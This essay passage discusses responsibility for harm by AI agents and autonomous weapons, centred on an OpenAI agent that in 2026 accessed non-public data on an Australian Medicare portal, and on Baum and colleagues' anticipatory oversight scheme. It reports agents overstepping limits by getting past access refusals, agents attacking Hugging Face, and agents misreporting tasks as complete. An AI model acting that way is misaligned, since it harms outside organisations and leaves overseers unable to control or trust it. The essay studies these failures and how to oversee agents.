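In November 2026 the parties held their five-yearly review conference in Geneva. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Any party can block a decision, so majority support was not enough.

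The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected even to "negotiate". The experts are to recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take, according to the Turkish outlet Anews, so it may or may not be binding.

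Supporters of a treaty give several reasons. Austria told the United Nations preparatory meeting that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. Panama argued in the experts' debate that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible when a weapon causes a war crime. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people because it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that armed groups and police forces would acquire them.

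Opponents mostly argue that existing law is enough. Russia told the preparatory meeting that the law already applies fully to these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of control. It also claimed that the weapons can reduce harm in war. Israel also considers current law sufficient. India wants more deliberation and worries about stigmatising the technology and hindering legitimate research. The United States asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply.

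The opponents have a point about precautions, because Article 57 already requires an attacker to verify targets whatever tools she uses. They are less convincing about criminal responsibility, since the existing doctrine depends on a human subordinate who commits a crime. A treaty could require armies to name the person who must know a weapon's limits and set its boundaries, making it harder for everyone to plead ignorance.

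Even a binding version of the September elements would not have covered Lavender as the sources described it, because officers still chose each man they attacked. An army could stay outside such a treaty by having an officer choose each target from the list, even if he has only 20 seconds for each name.

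## An agent that acts alone, and harm with no one at fault

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without asking permission for each one. It can do harm during an innocent task, whereas the operator of a weapon that finds its own targets at least decides to launch an attack. In June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, assigned an agent to research medical spending. The agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website without being told to, and nobody noticed for weeks.

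### The Medicare portal

The website was a statistics portal where researchers look up aggregate figures for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the fullest timeline, based on emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

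| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach during a review of billions of past test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, receives security tips from the public |
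| 11 September | Agency staff saw the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach |
| 24 September | The government announced it |

OpenAI had started its review after its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The agent did see other data, including aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

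On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and had since learned that it was better to give notice even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without the company's email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five Australian government websites, and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

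The government ordered a rapid review, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, though it has not released the full report. It plans mandatory safety standards and a regulator that can fine AI companies. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that it had not, but also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The question therefore remains largely untested.

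### Care before, during and after

Nobody chose the breach, so if anyone is to blame for it, they are to blame for something else that they did choose.

OpenAI chose to run an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models and to let it reach real websites. It may have had a good reason to remove the safeguards, such as learning what a model can do without them. But an agent with fewer internal restraints needs firmer limits on what it can reach. OpenAI could have given it copies of public web pages, or made it stop whenever a site refused access.

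Whether the company should have expected trouble depends on the view of foresight. The breach happened before the attack on Hugging Face, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says it could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, so it was probably unforeseeable on the strict view. On the looser view, a firm that builds agents to work around obstacles can foresee that one will work around an obstacle it should have respected. The published accounts leave out who approved the test and what limits it had, so they are not enough to determine how much blame anyone deserves for this stage.

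No person could have been expected to watch the agent while it ran, since spending one second on each of a billion runs would take almost 32 years. Software has to raise the alarm, and in this case there was reason for one, because the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. In September Marles described the agent's contacts with that agency as "entirely normal", since they had yielded only public information. A monitor that checks only what an agent obtains would also treat those contacts as normal, and would miss the failed attempt that came before the successful one.

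Services Australia did not notice the intrusion either. It had its own duty to monitor its systems, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would examine why the breach had gone undetected. The agency's failure does not excuse OpenAI, which could have read its own logs without the agency's help.

The clearest fault came afterwards, when OpenAI delayed telling the agency about the breach. People at OpenAI knew about it by 12 August and could have emailed the agency that day, so they met both the control and knowledge conditions. They waited 29 days. OpenAI said it was "validating and investigating the facts", and some checking was reasonable, but an early email could have said that the facts were uncertain. The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach with a weakness that anyone else might have found. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had reacted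 at the same speed, the portal would have been offline by 17 August.

The review suggests a new "failure to prevent" offence that could apply even when nobody chose the harmful act. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit it if it was responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". On that wording, prosecutors would have to show a lack of due diligence, but not obviously that anyone wanted the breach. A company that took every reasonable step would not commit this offence, even if its agent did serious damage.

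The government plans to deal with late notice through a separate duty to report, not through this offence. HeadTopics says companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. This seems wise, because a company that discovers a breach nobody else has noticed has a reason to keep quiet, and a heavy fine for the breach would strengthen it.

### Setting an agent's terms in advance

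If nobody can usefully watch an agent at work, most of the care has to come before it starts and after it finishes. Baum, Kiener and colleagues work out what that care involves in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (September 2026). In their example, an agent handles correspondence for the leader of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, and schedules or declines meetings, dealing with dozens of items an hour.

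Suppose the agent handles 40 items an hour in a 40-hour week. If the person overseeing it spent 30 seconds approving each one, she would need more than 13 hours a week and would lose much of the benefit of having an agent. She could instead read a summary now and then, but the harm may already be done by then.

Some of the harm also can't be seen in any single decision. Each time the agent declines a meeting, it may have a good reason, such as a full diary. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals may fall on them. If students make 20 of the week's 60 requests and the agent declines 14 of those and 6 of the other 40, it has turned down 70% of the students' requests and 15% of everyone else's. The group leader would never have approved this, since supervising students is part of her job. The agent might similarly forward an unpublished manuscript to half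 a dozen people, each with a plausible reason to see it, and so spread confidential work much further than she would allow.

Baum and colleagues propose that she write down in advance the terms on which the agent acts for her. This document, which they call a "normative agenda", has four kinds of content. The last column of the table applies them to the task that OpenAI's agent had.

| Content | For the group leader's agent | For an agent researching medical spending |
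|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Deal with routine correspondence, and put students before journalists when they compete for time | Find published figures |
| Limits | Do not send out unpublished manuscripts | Use only what a website offers to the public |
| Considerations | She owes her students guidance and her collaborators confidentiality | Other organisations are entitled to control their own systems |
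| Escalation triggers | Ask her before declining a second request from the same student | Stop and report if a website refuses access |

The considerations are for cases that the limits do not cover, since nobody can list every situation in advance and a good rule may have exceptions. For instance, the agent may normally decline uninvited media requests, but not when the journalist is an old collaborator. The triggers bring a person back in at points she has chosen, so advance oversight supplements live intervention rather than replacing it.

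In the terms of the tracking test, the agenda gives the agent the group leader's distal reasons, meaning her longer-term plans and commitments. An agent could handle each message sensibly and still miss these. Baum and colleagues also use the agenda to answer Veluwenkamp's objection that tracking reasons everyone shares cannot show who is responsible. They reply that these reasons bind the group leader through her roles. Many people have reason to care about students, but she supervises these students. They accept that the reply works only where someone occupies such a role.

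The agenda is useful only if something makes the agent follow it. Designers can train the agent to respond to the reasons in the agenda, build restrictions into the agent's software, or put barriers around the agent, such as limits on which networks it can reach. Baum and colleagues expect all three to be necessary.

### Inspection and revision

After the agent has worked for a while, the group leader inspects what it did and revises the agenda. She has to look for patterns across many actions, because the refusals to students show up there. She may also realize, only when she sees the week's figures, that she thinks students matter more than journalists, which she had taken for granted and never written down. Students and collaborators should also be able to object, and to see enough of the record to do so.

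The agent must therefore be designed to represent the agenda as a set of reasons with exceptions, keep records that a busy person can read, and adopt revisions quickly and reliably. Even correct explanations would fail the second requirement if there were too many for anyone to read.

Current agents may not meet these demands. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and others that catalogued eleven kinds of failure in live agents, including agents that reported a task as complete when it was not. An inspector who relied on such a report would not discover the failure. Baum and colleagues conclude that if designers cannot meet the demands for a high-risk agent, nobody should deploy it until they can. They limit this strict conclusion to high-risk systems, since it would be excessive for a low-risk agent, such as one that only sorts messages.

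### Who answers for which failure

The account also assigns each kind of failure to someone.

| What goes wrong | Example | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The group leader never wrote that students should get priority | The group leader |
| Translation | She wrote it, but the software could not represent it or lost it in an update | The designer |
| Compliance | The software held the rule, and the agent declined the students anyway | The designer |
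| Inspection | Nobody examined the week's refusals | The group leader if she did not bother, the designer if the records were unreadable |
| None of these | She and the designer did everything properly, and harm followed | The group leader, without blame |

If the group leader left out the students through carelessness, she is also open to blame. If she could not reasonably have been expected to think of the problem, she still owes the students an account but has an excuse. Several people can also be answerable for one harm, and each can owe the student a full answer. Baum and colleagues argue that giving the designer more responsibility does not leave the group leader with less.

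The Medicare breach shows how much the diagnosis depends on records. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". If nobody had told the agent to respect a refusal, that was a failure of specification, because an unstated intention does not constrain software. If the instructions were clear and the agent ignored them, it was a failure of compliance. The published documents do not show which failure occurred. Either way, OpenAI was both the designer and the organisation that set the task, so it could not refer the question to another party.

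OpenAI also failed to inspect its logs soon enough. The evidence was in the logs from June, but the company reviewed them only after the Hugging Face attack. It later said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on such a review, which covers about 50 petabytes of data. A company could reasonably hesitate to spend that much without cause, but OpenAI could still have sampled the runs most likely to cause trouble, such as those that lacked normal safeguards and accessed outside websites.

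Baum and colleagues wrote their scheme for one person who supervises agents, and they say it needs further work before it covers institutions. In a large company, the employee who writes an agent's instructions may not be the one who reads the logs. Investigators could then use the scheme to identify which task someone had neglected, but they would still have to find out whose task it was.

### Luck and paperwork

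One objection to the scheme is that it holds people responsible for luck. Two group leaders might write identical agendas, neither of which says what to do when a trusted collaborator is also a journalist. One receives a message from such a person, her agent forwards a confidential draft, and a newspaper prints it. The other never receives such a message. It seems unfair to treat them differently when they took the same care.

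Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal shifts the role of luck without removing it. It now matters whether the agenda happened to anticipate the cases that came up, rather than whether the agent happened to act well on a given day. They reply that both leaders are answerable for what their agents do, whether things go well or badly. Luck affects what kind of answer a leader will need, and an honest failure to anticipate a case can count as an excuse. They add that accepting some luck is part of having a role.

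The reply protects the unlucky leader from blame in principle, but in practice only she will have to explain herself, because nobody asks about a leak that did not happen. People who know about the leak may also think the missing rule was obvious. A fair inquiry would have to judge her agenda by what she could have known when she wrote it. Comparing it with the agendas of people in similar jobs whose agents caused no trouble would help.

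A more serious worry is that written agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control, because an organisation could produce both every month without anyone reading them or changing anything. Baum and colleagues cite Faas and colleagues on pseudo-choices, and admit that their proposal could turn into "oversight theatre". They reply that an agenda that sets out reasons looks different from a tick-box form, and that examining patterns across many actions differs from merely filing the logs. They add that the person in charge has to answer for the harm whether or not she completed the paperwork, so it cannot protect her.

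They claim only that these features make a sham easier to recognise, which is about right, because a determined organisation could hire someone to write convincing reasons. A better test is to change the agenda and see whether the agent's behaviour changes with it. If the group leader tells her agent to put students first and it still refuses 70% of them, she does not control it, however good her records are.

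The scheme also adds a lot of work to her job, since she has to read the records regularly, notice what is missing and rewrite the agenda. Baum and colleagues say that employers must treat the time for this as a requirement. An employer who buys the agent to save her time may be reluctant to do so, but if it gives her no time to inspect the records, much of the blame for any failure of inspection moves to the employer.

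### A loss that nobody could fairly have prevented

The hardest case is the last row of the table, in which everyone was careful. Suppose Carmen runs deliveries for a food cooperative, and an agent books its 20,000 collections a year. She chose a well-tested agent, wrote clear terms for it, told it when to ask her, and reads its records every week. One Friday, while cancelling another farm's collection, the agent also cancels the one for Jonas, a cheesemaker, and €8,000 worth of his cheese spoils on a loading dock over a hot weekend. The designer's engineers examine the logs and cannot work out why the agent did it.

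The tests had suggested that the agent would make about one serious mistake a year, though they had not turned up one like this. The staff who used to book the collections made about five a year. Having a person check the bookings would cost €2 per booking, or €40,000 a year, and prevent at most €8,000 of losses. Suppose also that no cheaper check would have caught the error. By the Hand formula, neither Carmen nor the designer was negligent.

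Matthias would see a responsibility gap here, because nobody had the control that blame requires. Other philosophers disagree about whether such a gap exists and what to do if it does.

### Whether there is a gap at all

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) that there are no responsibility gaps, because when a machine does harm, either the harm is blameless or someone is indirectly to blame, such as a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator. They think the real problem is a "control gap", which exists when a machine is riskier than is morally acceptable. Baum and colleagues follow them in taking the task to be building systems with an acceptable level of risk rather than finding someone to blame.

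On this account, no one is to blame for Jonas's loss, as when hail destroys a crop. The agent makes fewer serious mistakes than the people it replaced, so its risk is probably acceptable. If it made fifty such mistakes a year, it would have a control gap, and whoever knowingly released it or kept using it would be to blame. Jonas can ask for the agent's error rate to learn whether he has a grievance, but he gets nothing else if the rate is acceptable.

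A defender of responsibility gaps could answer that an agent is not like hail. If a clerk had got past the refusals on the Medicare portal, people would rightly blame her, and the breach is just as serious when software does it. Blame therefore seems called for, but there is nobody to blame. A good reply for Hindriks and Veluwenkamp is that people also feel angry when a dog bites them, yet nobody thinks there is a responsibility gap if the owner was careful. Anger at an agent may show how much its behaviour resembles a person's without showing that any person deserves blame.

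Their view leaves open the difficult question of what risk is acceptable, and to whom. Even if errors average only one in 20,000 bookings, they may fall mainly on people with perishable goods. Jonas would then carry most of the risk while the whole cooperative shares the savings, and he could reasonably say the risk was acceptable to everyone except him.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, deny that a single argument can show whether the gap exists. They distinguish four kinds of gap, not all of which arise in Jonas's case.

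- A **culpability gap** exists when someone's legitimate excuse leaves nobody to blame for a wrong. They would probably find one here.
- A **moral accountability gap** exists when people cannot explain their actions to one another because they relied on a system they do not understand. Carmen cannot tell Jonas why the agent cancelled his collection, so this gap exists too.
- A **public accountability gap** exists when citizens cannot get an explanation of what a public body has done. It does not arise in a private cooperative.
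- An **active responsibility gap** exists when the people who design or use a system are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unmotivated to carry it out. Carmen and the designer knew their duties and did them.

Each gap needs a different remedy. More detailed logs might help Carmen explain the error but would not make anyone culpable. A law that made the designer pay would compensate Jonas without explaining the error. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise people who expect a single technical or legal device to solve the whole problem. They favour designing the entire arrangement of people, rules and software for meaningful human control.

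Jonas can ask for several things separately. For example, he can ask for an explanation even if he accepts that nobody was to blame. The culpability gap is the weak point, because if everyone really was careful, it is unclear that anyone did wrong, and then there is no missing culprit. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's practical reply is that people who can systematically avoid blame have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. So a cooperative whose losses were always blameless would deserve a closer look, even if one blameless loss is no cause for concern.

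### Welcoming the gap, or filling it voluntarily

John Danaher suggests in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that people should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic because strong moral considerations conflict and every option wrongs someone or sacrifices something important. A person who makes such a choice may feel guilty for years, and handing it to a colleague only moves the burden. Handing it to a machine can spare everyone that burden, but only if people accept that nobody is responsible for the result.

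Jonas's loss does not fit this argument, since nothing of value competed with collecting his cheese. Suppose instead that a heatwave leaves the cooperative with one refrigerated van, which has room for either Jonas's cheese or a neighbour's fish, and the family whose goods are left behind may lose its business. If the agent chooses, Carmen does not have to decide which of two friends to ruin. Jonas gains some assurance that she did not favour the neighbour, but the rest of the benefit goes to Carmen. A victim might fairly complain that he lost the right to an explanation for the sake of her peace of mind.

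The argument is stronger for graver choices that someone has to make repeatedly, where the burden can break people. Even then, the gap in responsibility may be smaller than it looks, because somebody decided that the agent should make these choices and by what standard, and she can be asked to defend that decision. She has replaced many painful choices with one general choice, which may well be an improvement, but she still has some responsibility.

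Maximilian Kiener takes the opposite approach in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022). He assumes that responsibility gaps exist and asks whether people can fill them just by saying so. A person can make a forbidden act permissible just by consenting to it, and Kiener argues that people can similarly make themselves answerable for harm that an AI system has caused, even after the event. He rejects a proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens that a military commander should agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does. He thinks people can instead take on a duty to answer.

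If Carmen tells Jonas that she will answer for the lost cheese, he gains someone who owes him an explanation and perhaps an apology, when he might otherwise have had nobody. This matters because victims often want someone to take their loss seriously. Decent people already answer for losses in this way.

But this proposal depends on Carmen's willingness. The people with the most to explain may be the least willing to volunteer, and if she says nothing, Jonas has no complaint against her under this proposal alone. A company that was at fault could also offer to answer for an accident to look generous. OpenAI's apology in September was an admission that it should have handled its response better, so nobody should mistake it for a favour.

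### Answering without being at fault

Strict answerability, which Baum and colleagues take from Kiener and apply to agents, does not require a volunteer. Like the lorry driver who was not at fault, Carmen owes an answer because her role obliged her to guard against this kind of loss, and she owes it even if she met that obligation.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can answer only for what she had an opportunity to avoid. Carmen did not know on Friday that the agent was about to cancel the wrong collection, so she had no chance to respond to the reasons against it. Kiener grants that answerability requires an opportunity, but distinguishes two kinds. Carmen had none when the agent acted, but she did have one earlier, when she chose the agent, wrote its terms and read its records. With each precaution, she was responding to the reasons that make spoiled goods bad, even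 though she could not foresee this particular loss.

On this view, a person's role limits what they are answerable for. Without that limit, the view could make everyone answerable for everything, because an earlier opportunity to take precautions is easy to find. Jonas himself, for example, could have phoned on Friday to confirm the collection. Guarding against lost goods is Carmen's job, not that of the neighbour who drove past the loading dock. The view is therefore only as clear as the role, and people who work with AI agents often have roles that nobody has defined very well.

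Jonas has a right to demand an answer, even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did. Carmen can argue that the cancellation was correct, admit that it was a mistake but offer an excuse, deny that the agent caused the loss, or show that this kind of loss was outside her role. If none of these replies is available, she can acknowledge what happened and apologise. In this case, she would admit the mistake, show Jonas the tests and the weekly checks, and explain why nobody is to blame.

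The duty to answer still helps Jonas, even though he ends up hearing that everyone did their best, because he did not know that on Monday morning, when all he had was a dock full of spoiled cheese. The example stipulated that everyone was careful, but in real life someone has to find out. If Carmen had to answer only when she was at fault, Jonas would need to prove her fault before he could ask about it. A duty to answer in every case would also have required OpenAI to explain itself to Services Australia before it had decided how serious the breach was.

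For this purpose, strict answerability does more for a victim than the other proposals, and it is compatible with most of them. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could accept it, since it does not imply that anyone deserves blame. It conflicts more directly with Danaher's view, because a person who must always answer for her agent's tragic choices is not fully relieved of the burden of making them.

None of these answers gets Jonas his €8,000 back. Baum and colleagues say that compensation is a separate question, though it helps a victim to know whom to ask. The law could make someone pay regardless of fault, as it does for some defective products, but the cooperative does not have to wait for a court. Spread over 20,000 collections, one such loss a year comes to 40 cents per collection. If the members added that to every booking and paid it to whoever suffered the loss, Jonas would get his money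 back without having to prove that anyone was at fault.
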